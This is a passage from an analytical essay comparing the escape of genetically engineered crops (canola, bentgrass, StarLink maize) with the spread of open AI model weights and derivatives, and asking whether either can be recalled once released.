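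The crops that formed lasting populations were oilseed rape (which includes canola), cotton, alfalfa, papaya and creeping bentgrass, a grass used on golf courses. Over 400 populations of engineered oilseed rape grew along transport routes in Japan, where no farmer may plant it. In three western American states, more than 100 of 404 roadside sites with feral alfalfa had engineered plants. Engineered cotton grew wild in four regions of Mexico, and genetic evidence indicated that it had been there for several generations.

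Maize, soybeans, squash and sugar beet did not escape in this way, although farmers had planted the first two on a huge scale for over twenty years. Ellstrand attributes the difference mostly to their seeds. Oilseed rape has around 200,000 seeds to the pound, and its pods burst open before and during the harvest. Bentgrass seeds are about a quarter the size of oilseed rape seeds. Maize, soybeans and squash have large seeds that stay on the plant until somebody removes them, and farmers dig up sugar beet before it sets seed. The escapees also tended to be species that already lived wild or feral without engineering. Four of the five escapees live for several years, unlike any of the crops that did not escape, and Ellstrand says he doesn't know why this matters so much.

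The two routes to systemic harm, ubiquity and spread in the wild, involve largely different plants. Maize and soybeans are grown everywhere but survive poorly without farmers, while bentgrass, which escaped most successfully, was never sold. An argument that cites both the spread of engineered genes and the dominance of engineered maize therefore combines facts about different crops. Canola comes closest to having both traits, since it is a major food crop that also goes feral easily.

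Ellstrand also counts a roadside population as "persistent" even if it would die out without the seed that keeps falling off passing trucks. Such a population lasts for years, but people could probably end it by covering the trucks. Only a minority of the cases involve genes that moved into truly wild populations, the outcome that worried biologists most at the start.

### Canola on the roadsides of North Dakota

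Two surveys of North Dakota, eleven years apart, help to distinguish roadside canola that sustains itself from canola that grows there only because trucks keep spilling seed. The state grows most of the canola in the United States, and nearly all of it is engineered to survive one of two weedkillers, glyphosate (sold as Roundup) or glufosinate. In the summer of 2010, Schafer, Ross and colleagues drove 5,600 km of the state's main roads for *The Establishment of Genetically Engineered Canola Populations in the U.S.* (2011). They stopped every five miles, counted the canola plants in a 50-metre strip, and tested one randomly chosen plant per site for the two proteins that give the tolerance. Travers, Bishop and Sagers repeated the survey in 2021 for *Persistence of genetically engineered canola populations in the U.S.* (2024).

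| | 2010 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites surveyed | 634 | 623 |
| Sites with canola | 45% | 42% |
| Canola plants counted | 18,960 | 9,884 |
| Tested plants tolerant to glyphosate only | 41% | 8% |
| Tested plants tolerant to glufosinate only | 39% | 67% |
| Tested plants tolerant to both | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Tested plants with neither engineered trait | 20% | 24% |

The share of sites with canola hardly changed between the two surveys. The number of plants fell by almost half while the area planted with canola grew by about 26%, but plant counts are a less reliable comparison because 2021 was a year of severe drought and the two papers describe survey strips of different widths.

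The mix of traits on the roadsides changed a great deal between 2010 and 2021. If the populations of 2010 had mostly reproduced on their own, about half of the engineered roadside plants should still have tolerated glyphosate in 2021, but only about a tenth did. Farmers had meanwhile switched to glufosinate-tolerant varieties, and nearly 90% of the plants that Travers and colleagues tested at the edges of 58 canola fields tolerated glufosinate. The roadsides had come to resemble the fields next to them, which suggests that fresh seed had replaced most of the old populations. Selection is a less likely explanation, because road crews who spray glyphosate would have favoured the glyphosate-tolerant plants, which became rare.

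But some of the canola does seem to reproduce by itself. In 2010 most of the roadside plants had flowers or fruit about four weeks before the fields bloomed, so they had probably grown from seed already in the soil. Schafer and colleagues also found two plants that tolerated both weedkillers, a combination no seed company had developed, so engineered varieties must have crossed, either in the fields or beside the road. In 2021 the surveyors found ten feral plants far from any field, road or processing plant, compared with three in 2010, and two populations in protected natural areas.

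The plants with neither trait are harder to explain. They made up about a quarter of the 2021 sample, though the latest published estimate is that roughly 95% of planted canola was engineered. The rise from 20% to 24% could be chance, but the gap between roadside and field is too large for that. Some of these plants may belong to a conventional variety that the test strips can't identify. Others may descend from older feral canola, or from engineered plants whose offspring lost the gene. Travers and colleagues think selection may be working against the gene outside the fields. If so, canola persists better there than the engineered gene does, and the 2014 argument is about the gene.

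### What decides whether a gene stays

Population geneticists have a standard model for a gene that keeps arriving from outside. Picture a wild population beside a field. In each generation a fraction *m* of its genes comes from the crop, and plants with the engineered gene leave 1 − *s* offspring for every one that other plants leave. If *p* is the share of the wild population's genes that are of the engineered type, new arrivals raise it by about *m*(1 − *p*) per generation, and selection lowers it by about *sp*(1 − *p*). The two effects balance when

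*p* = *m*/*s*,

provided that the cost *s* is greater than the inflow *m*. With *m* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.1, the gene settles at 10%. It will stay at that level for as long as the farmer next door keeps planting, and a surveyor who returned every year would reasonably call it persistent.

If the planting stops, the ratio of engineered to other genes is multiplied by 1 − *s* in each generation. Starting at 10%, the gene falls below 4% within ten generations and below 1% after 23. A gene with a smaller disadvantage declines much more slowly. With *s* = 0.02 and the same inflow, the gene settles at 50% and takes about 228 generations to fall to 1% after the inflow ends. For an annual plant that is more than two centuries, so a gene can be effectively permanent even while it is declining.

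Selection does not remove a neutral gene (*s* = 0). The gene accumulates while the crop supplies it, and afterwards its frequency stays the same on average, though random changes can eliminate it from a small population. A gene that helps its carriers needs no further supply, and a single successful cross may be enough to start it spreading. Ellstrand gives the same rule in words and adds that a gene's effect on its carriers depends on the environment. Virus-resistant papaya spread among feral plants in Hawaii, where a virus had been wiping papayas out, and 22% of the feral plants sampled on two islands carried engineered genes. Researchers who looked for virus-resistant squash among free-living squash in the United States, where viruses do little to limit the plants, found none.

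The condition that *s* exceeds *m* matters too. *Applying gene flow science to environmental policy needs* (2016), by Ridley and Alexander of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), mentions a model by Haygood and colleagues in which a small, steady inflow of crop genes could bring even a disfavoured gene to fixation, the point at which every plant has it. In the simple model above, this happens whenever *m* is at least as large as *s*. Selection can act only while more than one version of the gene is present, so once the wild version has gone, ending the inflow no longer helps. Fixation is then an absorbing state in the sense used in the earlier discussion of ruin, although what is lost is one version of one gene in one population.

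One of Ellstrand's cases looks like the declining kind. Engineered oilseed rape crossed with wild birdsrape at two places in Quebec, and the gene persisted there for several years but had become less common when researchers last sampled the plants. The roadside canola in North Dakota looks more like a population sustained by a large *m*. If farmers could be persuaded to stop planting, neither case would count as spread beyond recall, but creeping bentgrass probably would.

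### The grass that nobody could call back

In the 1990s, Scotts, a lawn and garden company, and Monsanto began developing a creeping bentgrass that would survive the herbicide glyphosate, so that groundskeepers could spray a golf course and kill only the weeds. In 2002, before the government had approved the grass for general use, contractors planted 162 hectares of it for seed near Madras in central Oregon. The state's department of agriculture had chosen the site to keep the grass away from the Willamette Valley, the centre of Oregon's grass seed industry, and had set a 4,500-hectare control area around it. Farmers planted a smaller area across the state line in Idaho.

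Bentgrass is close to a worst case for containment because it lives for years, spreads by runners as well as seed, releases its pollen to the wind and crosses with several wild relatives. In August 2003, after the crop had been cut, two windstorms hit the Oregon fields and carried off ripe seed heads. EPA scientists found that pollen had also fertilised test plants about 13 miles downwind, the farthest distance they measured, and wild grass of another species nearly nine miles away, according to Landscape Architect's *Scotts Fined $500,000*.

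Scotts destroyed the Oregon fields after that harvest and sent out crews to remove the escaped plants. In *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass and hybridization* (2017), Zapiola and Mallory-Smith of Oregon State University describe collecting seed from plants along canals, ditches and roadsides from 2003 to 2006, growing it in a greenhouse and spraying the seedlings with glyphosate. Among seedlings from ordinary bentgrass, 2.7% had picked up the gene in 2003, 1.25% in 2004, 0.25% in 2005 and none in 2006. Taken alone, this decline suggests the escape was dying out.

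Yet 62% of the established bentgrass plants tested in 2006 were engineered. One reason is that seed had spread as well as pollen, and a tolerant plant passes the gene to nearly all of its seed. The other is that irrigation managers and farmers kept spraying glyphosate along the water. As an illustration, suppose that 2% of the grass in a ditch is tolerant and that each spraying kills 95% of the rest. The tolerant share rises to 29% after one spraying and 89% after two. Earlier experiments had found that the gene neither helped nor harmed the grass where nobody sprayed. In the model's terms, the gene was neutral in open country and strongly favoured where people were trying to kill the grass.

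Zapiola and Mallory-Smith confirmed 82 engineered seedlings from crosses with redtop, a related grass, and one from a cross with a different genus. Crews looking for bentgrass may not recognise such hybrids and may leave them standing. The researchers returned at least once a year from 2008 to 2016 and found engineered plants every time, most recently 13 years after the fields had gone.

In November 2007 Scotts settled with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the branch of the US Department of Agriculture that oversees engineered plants, and agreed to pay $500,000, the legal maximum. APHIS alleged that the company had broken the rules for field trials in 19 states over several years, and had failed to run the Oregon trial in a way that kept the grass from persisting in the environment. In 2010 landowners in Malheur County, on Oregon's eastern border, noticed that Roundup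 no longer killed the grass in their ditches. The engineered grass had spread across the Snake River from the Idaho fields.

According to the magazine High Country News, the clean-up there kept failing because the ditches were full in summer, when the grass flowered, and glyphosate was the only weedkiller approved for use near water. Crews could spray other weedkillers only in spring and autumn. In spring 2016 Scotts knew of 400 places in Malheur County where the grass was still growing, a company executive told Newsweek (*USDA Agrees to Not Regulate Genetically Modified Grass On the Loose*), but some local farmers thought there were more. The manager of a large irrigation project put the affected area at about 20 square miles.

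Scotts and Monsanto had given up on selling the grass by then, but they asked APHIS to deregulate it, which would end federal oversight. In a 2015 deal, Scotts promised not to market the grass, to continue control work for three years and to give technical advice until 2023. Oregon's agriculture department objected, and most of the nearly 6,000 public comments were hostile. But APHIS could refuse only if the grass was a "plant pest", a category meant for insects, microbes and parasites that damage plants, and being a troublesome weed did not qualify it. APHIS deregulated the grass in January 2017, announcing the decision in *USDA Announces Deregulation of GE Creeping Bentgrass* (2017). The law had no good way to handle a plant that was harmless enough to approve but impossible to get back, and the burden of living with it shifted towards people who had never wanted it.

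Things improved a little a few months later, when regulators, with Scotts' help, approved a second weedkiller for summer use around the ditches. A local farm representative was cautiously optimistic about controlling the grass, but not about eradicating it. ScottsMiracle-Gro's *GLYPHOSATE TOLERANT CREEPING BENTGRASS RESOURCES*, an undated company web page, still lists three counties where the grass is found and describes the finds as "consistently decreasing". The page gives no counts, and the company has an obvious interest in reporting a decline.

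Spread and irreversibility, the first two links of the ecological argument, therefore hold for bentgrass about as well as they could for any crop. But after fifteen years beyond anyone's control, the escaped grass was mainly a nuisance. It clogs irrigation ditches, collects sediment and costs a reported $250,000 a year to control. Farmers feared that it would get into export crops and cause buyers to reject them, but High Country News reported no such case.

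### StarLink, which people did withdraw

StarLink maize, by contrast, dwindled after it was withdrawn. The company Aventis had engineered it to produce an insect-killing protein, and in 1998 the EPA approved it for animal feed but not for human food, because it couldn't rule out that the protein caused allergies. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that tests had found StarLink in taco shells. Food companies recalled about 300 products, Aventis gave up its right to sell the seed, and the government helped buy back what remained. Mills and exporters tested grain for years and found less and less StarLink, and in 2008 federal regulators stopped recommending the tests.

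Ellstrand leaves StarLink out of his 14 cases because nobody had found it growing outside cultivation. Maize rarely survives unless a farmer sows it, because its kernels stay on the cob, and most American maize farmers buy new seed each year. In the model's terms, the inflow stopped and nothing in the wild could replace it. Bentgrass had escaped from 162 hectares, while farmers had planted StarLink on hundreds of times that area, so the size of the release was a poor guide to whether anybody could undo it.

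The recall came after people had eaten the maize. Government scientists tested blood from people who reported reactions and found no sign of an allergy to the protein. If these people had been allergic, even a perfect recall would have come too late for them, and the crop's inability to survive in the wild would not have helped.

### What the critics say, and the replies

Critics of the 2014 paper include Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and scepticism, and Giovanni Tagliabue, an independent scholar of biotechnology policy. Between them, they object that spread is not the same as harm, that ecosystems damp many disturbances before they travel far, and that GMOs are not a single class of risk.

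The record supports the first objection so far. Ellstrand found problems in only a minority of his 14 cases, and all of them were weeds that people could no longer kill with their usual herbicide. Canola that tolerates several weedkillers has become a significant weed in parts of Canada, and farmers there have to use less convenient products. Taleb and colleagues would answer, as they answered Charles, that their principle doesn't require evidence of harm. That is a fair reply to somebody who treats a lack of damage as proof of safety, but an argument from connectedness needs a mechanism, and the reply doesn't supply one. For herbicide tolerance the connections are weak, because the trait is useful to a plant only where someone sprays, which limits the damage to those places.

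Both sides rely on nature's ability to absorb disturbances, and Taleb and colleagues deny only that it extends to engineered plants. But how the engineered plants in these surveys behaved depended on their seeds, their lifespans and how useful the inserted trait was, much as a breeder would have predicted for conventional varieties. Ridley and Alexander report that 22 of the world's 25 most important crops exchange genes with free-living relatives, so crop genes were entering wild populations long before genetic engineering.

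That history is only partly reassuring, because ecosystems don't always damp the effects of gene flow. Crossing with the domesticated coconut palm drove its wild ancestor to extinction, and crosses between conventional crops and wild plants produced Europe's weed beet. The loss of the wild coconut was ruin by any reasonable definition, but only for one population of plants. Gene flow can therefore do permanent local damage, even from conventional crops, but there is still no example of either conventional or engineered crops causing harm across whole ecosystems.

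The objection about risk classes is the strongest of the three. In 1990, Ellstrand and his colleague Hoffman predicted that the effects of crossing with weeds would depend more on the crop, the wild relative and the gene than on how the gene got into the crop. The papaya and the squash fit this prediction, since both were engineered to resist viruses but only one of them spread. American regulation has shown the problem with classifying plants by how they were engineered. APHIS could examine a plant if its makers had used DNA from a plant pest, as most did in the early years. By 2018, about 60 engineered organisms, including four grasses from Scotts, were outside its authority because their makers had used other tools.

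Taleb and colleagues can reply that they mean mainly gene transfer, a narrower class than "GMO". They can also point to Ellstrand's review, which reports that free-living engineered plants have caused problems somewhat more often than conventional crops that went feral. He attributes this to tolerance of new herbicides, not to genetic engineering itself. But engineers made that trait common, so the method matters at least indirectly, because it affects what people can build and how widely they can plant it within a few years.

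The 2014 paper also rejects the idea that biologists should have the last word on these risks, comparing them to a carpenter who built a roulette wheel but is no authority on a gambler's odds of ruin. That is right for the mathematics of repeated exposure. But the odds on the ecological route depend on *m* and *s*, and nobody can find those without growing plants and counting their offspring. Similarly, anyone applying the argument to model weights would have to work out whether a release can be undone from what keeps the copies supplied and who gains from having them. The example of StarLink suggests that even a very large release can be undone.

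### Thirty years of surviving

If survival is the only evidence, the statistics support Taleb and colleagues against critics' common argument that people have grown and eaten these crops for three decades without a catastrophe. That argument repeats the Russian roulette fallacy. If each year since the mid-1990s counts as one exposure, then even with a 9.5% yearly chance of ruin, thirty clean years would happen about one time in twenty. At the usual standard of confidence, the clean record therefore excludes only yearly risks larger than 9.5%. Counting each field separately would lower that limit, but fields that share the same few genes are not independent exposures.

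Unlike the gambler with the revolver, who has heard only clicks and knows nothing about the remaining chambers, botanists know which species go feral and why, how quickly some of the genes decline, and how glyphosate tolerance affects a plant that nobody sprays. This knowledge is a better reason for confidence than the absence of disaster, and it would still be a good reason if the crops had been on sale for only ten years. But it applies only to the few traits and species that people have studied, and 12 of Ellstrand's 14 cases involve glyphosate tolerance.

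Thirty years is also a short time for a gene to spread through a plant population. If a gene at a frequency of 0.1% in an annual weed raised the number of surviving offspring by a tenth, which is a large advantage, its frequency would still be below 2% after thirty generations, and a survey that tested one plant per site could easily miss it. It would take 73 generations to reach 50%. A gene that escaped in the 1990s could therefore be spreading unnoticed now, though only if its benefit doesn't depend on a herbicide.

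Some harms from eating engineered crops could also have gone undetected. If engineered maize had a defect that made people ill within months or a few years, doctors would very probably have found it by now, given how many people eat it. But they would not yet have detected a harm that takes forty years to appear, or one too small to distinguish from the effects of everything else in the diet. Foods that aren't engineered could carry the same hidden harms, and a rule that forbade any food that might carry them would forbid most new foods.

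Carol Mallory-Smith, who identified the bentgrass in Malheur County, considers its tolerance a fairly harmless trait in the wild. She worries more about a weedy plant engineered to withstand drought, salt or heat, since those traits would be an advantage on land nobody farms. A tree may be the first real test of such an advantage. On 28 August 2026, according to National Law Review's *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance* (2026), APHIS stopped regulating an American chestnut engineered to tolerate the fungus that all but destroyed the species in the last century. The agency judged that the tree was unlikely to be a greater plant pest risk than an ordinary chestnut. Blight tolerance should help a chestnut wherever the fungus lives, even if nobody tends the tree, which appeals to people who want to restore the species to forests. Hardly any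 of the escapes so far spread because of such an advantage, so they are a poor guide to how far the chestnut might spread.

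## How copies and derivatives of open models spread, and whether they can be withdrawn

Botanists count escaped crop plants by driving along roads and testing leaves. Anyone counting the descendants of an open model can start from a public record. Every model uploaded to Hugging Face has a page where its developers can name the model they started from. Laufer and colleagues collected the data behind these pages for all 1.86 million models that were public on the site at the time.

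### Wide trees with a few long branches

They drew a link wherever a model's page named a parent, and noted whether the child was a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge. Fine-tunes accounted for 191,072 links. These formed 40,922 chains from a grandparent to a grandchild, and 10,965 that went a generation further. Since a fine-tune has only one parent, this means about 21% of the fine-tunes with a recorded parent also had a recorded grandparent, and fewer than 6% had a recorded great-grandparent.

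The trees are much wider than they are deep. Laufer and colleagues counted nearly 120 million pairs of siblings among the fine-tunes, an average of about 1,250 siblings each. A few very popular base models must account for most of these pairs, since a model with 500 children contributes 124,750. The researchers also measured structural virality, a term from studies of how posts spread online for the average number of links between two members of a tree. It is just under 2 for a model with a thousand children and no grandchildren, and 334 for a model whose thousand descendants form a single line. Many of the real trees have low values and resemble broadcasts from a single source, but some contain lines of descent nearly 40 generations long.

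The shape of a model's family tree matters for a recall because somebody has to find the derivatives first. If the makers of every derivative name the base model directly, one search finds them all. In a long chain, if one maker leaves the parent field blank, the search misses that model and everything below it. In IBM's Granite tree, described earlier, 128 of the 146 derivatives descended from two fine-tunes. If the makers of those two had left the field blank, a search starting from IBM's model would have missed both fine-tunes and all their descendants, which together make up 89% of the derivatives.

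The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again, as many products and ideas do when they spread through a network of people. The curves plot the models still on the site by the date developers created them, so a curve levels off when developers mostly stop building on a family, even if people still use it.

Merges were much rarer than other derivatives. Laufer and colleagues think merging could change the whole structure if it becomes popular, because each merge of two families joins their trees, and nearly all models might end up in one connected network. Tracing the descendants of one faulty model would then lead into most of the repository. However, simple averaging can't merge models whose weights have different shapes.

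### How big the families were in 2026

In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million public models and 13 million users. About half the models had fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular, or 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

Alibaba's Qwen is the largest family. In March, Hugging Face counted over 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. In an August report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. Fortune (2026) reported that same month that Alibaba itself claimed more than 300,000.

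These numbers are hard to compare with older ones. The August report put Qwen at 2.6 times Meta's total and 4.7 times the figure for Llama alone, which implies about 58,000 derivatives for Meta and 32,000 for Llama. A year earlier, the AI Frontiers essay had put Llama's figure at 140,000. Developers are unlikely to have deleted three quarters of Llama's derivatives in a year, so most of the difference probably comes from what each source counts as a derivative. Anyone planning a recall would first have to choose a definition, which could change the number of models to recall several-fold.

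Developers added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of 2026, or about 38,000 to 45,000 in all, which is 25% to 30% of the August total. This steady growth can fit with the S-shaped curves because Qwen is a brand that covers more than 460 models, and Laufer and colleagues treat each size of base model as the root of its own tree. Individual trees can level off while the brand keeps growing because Alibaba keeps publishing new base models. The roadside canola in North Dakota also depended on a continuing supply.

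Many people don't get their copy from the original maker. The third-largest source of derivatives in the August report was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized versions and versions prepared for fine-tuning. According to Hugging Face's spring report, models from independent or unaffiliated developers rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributed 21% of downloads to fine-tunes, 16% to models whose developers had continued the original broad training, and 4% to quantized copies. Models at least two derivations away from their base received 7%. If Alibaba deleted its own pages, much of the supply would remain available.

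Download counts are a poor measure of how many copies of a model exist. Alibaba claimed three billion downloads of its models in six months, while Hugging Face's figures for 2026 were 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But a test server that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year and no new users, and Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate the figures for small models. Download counts also omit copies made after the download, and a large firm can make a hundred copies from one download.

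### Copies and parents that nobody recorded

A map of Hugging Face shows only the derivatives that people chose to publish there. If a firm downloads a model, fine-tunes it on customer records and runs it on its own servers, the new version does not appear on the site. Nor does a copy that someone gives to a friend on a disk. People also share models on other public sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and can exchange large files directly through peer-to-peer networks.

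Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about their heritage, meaning which models they were derived from. Some of those are presumably base models, or abandoned experiments with no descendants, so 60% is not the share of derivatives that are hidden. But missing records make each later generation harder to trace. If each link had an independent 40% chance of being recorded, a search could trace only 6.4% of great-grandchildren back to the base model (0.4³ = 0.064).

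Crops are easier to trace in this respect, since the test strips in North Dakota worked whether or not a grower kept records. For models, the nearest equivalent is the weights themselves.

### Finding relatives from the weights

Training from scratch starts with random numbers, so two models trained separately have quite different weights even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning starts with the parent's numbers and usually moves them only slightly. Horwitz and colleagues therefore measure how far apart two models are by comparing them layer by layer. If u_l and v_l are the weights of layer *l* in the two models, and there are L layers, the distance is

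(1/L) Σ ‖u_l − v_l‖,

the average straight-line distance between matching layers. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of links separating two models in the tree.

Adapters leave an even clearer trace. A LoRA adapter adds a product BA to a table of weights, and this product has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few basic ones. With an adapter of width 8, the difference between parent and child has rank at most 8, whereas the difference between two unrelated tables with 4,096 rows and columns would almost certainly have rank close to 4,096. Siblings are recognisable too, because two children of the same base with adapters of widths 8 and 16 differ by a table of rank at most 24.

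Distance can show that two models are related but not which came first. For that, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

*k* = E[(*w* − μ)⁴] / (E[(*w* − μ)²])²,

where *w* is a weight in a layer, μ is the layer's average, and E means taking the average over the layer. For a bell curve *k* is 3, and outliers push it up. The researchers found that outliers accumulate while a model learns from broad data and become fewer during specialised fine-tuning. A specialised child should therefore have a lower total across its layers than its parent. Their program first groups models that are close together, then picks the set of links that gives every model except the root one parent at the smallest total cost, with a penalty for links that seem to point the wrong way. It needs to be told whether each model's latest training was broad or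 specialised.

Sometimes an investigator can query a model but can't get its weights, such as when a company runs a derivative behind its own interface. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tried to rebuild family trees from the probabilities that models assign to given answers. Fine-tuning on a task makes the answers in its training examples more probable, and later descendants tend to keep some of that increase. A child should therefore assign higher probabilities to these answers than its parent does on exactly one task, the one its maker has just added. It would differ from a more distant ancestor on several tasks, and from a sibling by having higher probabilities on some tasks and lower ones on others.

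They tested the idea on 25 small trees they had built, each with seven or nine models. With the actual training examples, their main method identified the right parent for 74% of the models, compared with about 17% for random guessing in a seven-model tree. A variant that required them to set a threshold reached 84%. However, an investigator tracing an inherited fault would rarely have the training examples. With similar examples that the models had not been trained on, the main method's accuracy fell to 56%. When the researchers compared weights directly, they recovered every link in every tree, but not which model in each link was the parent.

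The 56% result is an imperfect guide to how well a recall would work. To remove every descendant of a base model, an investigator only needs to know which models belong to its family, which should be easier than identifying each one's exact parent. But Ogawa and colleagues assumed family membership rather than testing it, because they gave their method the root of the tree, the full list of tasks and a set of models with no missing generations. They also left out merges. If the fault began in a popular fine-tune halfway down the tree, the investigator would also need to know the direction of descent, because only that model's descendants would have inherited the fault.

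Similarity also fades with each generation. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared both models' weights and their responses to chosen inputs, and trained a program to give related pairs a high score. In families of small image classifiers, the scores typically peaked as follows.

| Relation to the tested model | Similarity score |
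|---|---|
| Parent | 0.83–0.88 |
| Grandparent | 0.54–0.57 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.39–0.45 |
| Unrelated | 0.00–0.20 |

These ranges are far enough apart to distinguish models separated by four generations from unrelated models. If the score kept falling at a similar pace, it would reach the unrelated range within a few more generations, and some recorded lines are nearly 40 generations long. An investigator could still trace the chain one parent at a time if the intermediate models were available. The method is meant for ownership disputes, in which a court can compel someone to hand over a suspect model and the claimant supplies the evidence about the parent. A safety recall would involve thousands of strangers who had done nothing wrong and might not reply when contacted.

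Searching the public repository for derivatives of one base model seems feasible. Checking every model in the 2025 snapshot against that base would take 1.86 million comparisons, versus about 1.7 trillion to compare every pair, and most models could be ruled out immediately because their weights have the wrong shape. Ancestry inference can also repair bad records. But none of these methods can find a file that nobody has published, and comparing weights won't identify a distilled model.

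### What happened when makers tried to take models back

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and gave the files only to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies or download tools, but the torrent kept working. Within days of the leak, developers had the smaller versions running on laptops.

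That spring a group of academics published a fine-tune called Vicuna as a table of differences from LLaMA's weights, which users had to add to a copy of the original to get a working model. This respected Meta's licence, but it also shows how widely people assumed that anyone interested could get the original. In July Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, and most developers no longer had a reason to use the leaked files, although Meta had not recovered them.

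The French company Mistral made little effort to withdraw a leaked model. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded the model, called miqu, to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and suggested that the uploader credit Mistral. The leaked file was a quantized copy. People rarely make further derivatives from quantized copies, but users converted this one back to a format suitable for further work, then fine-tuned it and merged it with other models.

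Microsoft's WizardLM-2 comes closest to a controlled test of whether an open model can be withdrawn. In April 2024 a team at the company published two versions of this language model and said a third, with 70 billion weights, would follow within days. It withdrew the release after a day or so, explaining that it had forgotten to test the models for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the two published versions uploaded them again, as the licence allowed, and commercial services were still offering the larger one in 2025. The 70-billion-weight version, which the public had not yet been able to download, never came out.

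In August 2024, Runway deleted the Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator it had published almost two years earlier. It gave no public reason. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had previously found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the source of the model's training data, and had recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing versions without safeguards. The deletion broke programs that fetched the model from Runway's address, but their developers only had to switch to a copy that other users had put on the same site. That copy was still drawing heavy traffic in 2025, and the model's thousands of derivatives stayed online.

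Withdrawing derivatives has not worked much better. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned and removed models made to reproduce the likeness of real people. Most were small adapter files, which are easy to store in bulk. Users organised to save them, and in July the news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face, a bigger site.

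Some apparent withdrawals don't affect access to the weights. In November 2025 Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a web tool for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented a criminal allegation about her. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running them.

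These cases give a biased picture, because a withdrawal becomes well known mainly when it fails. Developers delete obscure models all the time, and many of those have probably vanished for good, since most models have few downloads. The cases support a narrower conclusion, that developers can't withdraw a model that a fair number of people want. This is still a problem for safety recalls, because a model capable enough to be dangerous is likely to be one that people want.

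### The arithmetic of a recall

Suppose that a model exists in 1,000 independent copies, and that an unusually effective campaign removes each one with a probability of 99%. The chance that none survives is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 0.004%. On average, ten copies would be left. For even odds of removing them all, the campaign could miss each copy with a probability of only about 0.07%.

This is the same calculation as the one for ruin, but here it works against the person trying to prevent the harm. It also assumes that each copy is deleted or kept independently of the others, which is too pessimistic for copies on public sites. If all 1,000 copies were on one site, and there was a 99% chance that its managers would agree to delete them, the recall would succeed 99 times in 100. With three such sites, it would still succeed 97 times in 100. But if there were also 20 copies on private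 disks, and each owner had an even chance of complying, the chance of complete success would fall to about one in a million. The total number of copies therefore matters less than the number held by people whom nobody can find or persuade.

Complete removal may also be the wrong target, because later spread depends on whether people duplicate the copies that remain. Population biologists use a simple model of births and deaths that fits this situation fairly well. Suppose each surviving copy produces new ones at a rate *b* and disappears at a rate *d*. If *b* is no greater than *d*, the population eventually dies out. If *b* is greater, the chance that a population that starts with *k* copies dies out is (*d*/*b*)ᵏ.

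An average campaign would leave ten copies. If people then made 11 new copies for every 10 that disappeared, the model would still have about a 39% chance of dying out. If they made two for every one that disappeared, the chance would be about 0.1%. A campaign that missed ten copies might therefore still eliminate a model nobody cared about, but it would almost certainly fail against WizardLM-2. Takedowns would also have to continue, because a single sweep changes the number of copies (*k*) but has no lasting effect on the rates at which copies are made (*b*) and disappear (*d*). The discussion of barriers and control covers how far the managers of public sites can change those rates.

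### A stored file and a model in use

The model of births and deaths treats all copies alike, but a file can persist without being copied, and this is its biggest difference from a plant. An annual weed has to leave offspring or disappear, and seeds lying in the soil gradually die. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. After ten years in a drawer, it will either work exactly as before or not at all, and its owner can guard against failure by making a second copy. In the crop model's terms, a stored file has no fitness cost, so nothing selects against it.

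But a stored model file does nothing by itself. Somebody has to copy it, find a machine that can run it, and keep choosing it over the alternatives. Users can abandon old models quickly. Hugging Face's spring report found that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release, and that engagement lasts about six weeks on average.

Some old models nevertheless stay in heavy use. No model from 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded by August, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), and models with fewer than a billion weights accounted for 83% of all downloads to date. Older models have had more time to accumulate downloads, and programmers have written them into software that fetches them automatically. Many do simple tasks. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot detects explicit images. The best evidence of long use therefore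 concerns small tools that nobody wants to recall, and little can be inferred from it about how long a large language model stays popular.

Download counts can't settle that question, since a person who already has the file doesn't need to download it again. *The ATOM Report* (2026) also uses data from OpenRouter, a service that sends people's requests to models hosted by various companies. These data reflect use more closely, but they cover only people who rent access to somebody else's copy. Users with the most to hide are likely to run models on private machines, and nobody has a good count of those models.

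Average use is an imperfect measure of danger, because a criminal needs only one working copy, however few other people still use the model. A new technique might also make an old model more capable than it was when people lost interest in it, as discussed under the argument from irreversibility. But a criminal would usually prefer a better model too, and if one is freely available, the old one adds little to what he could do without it.

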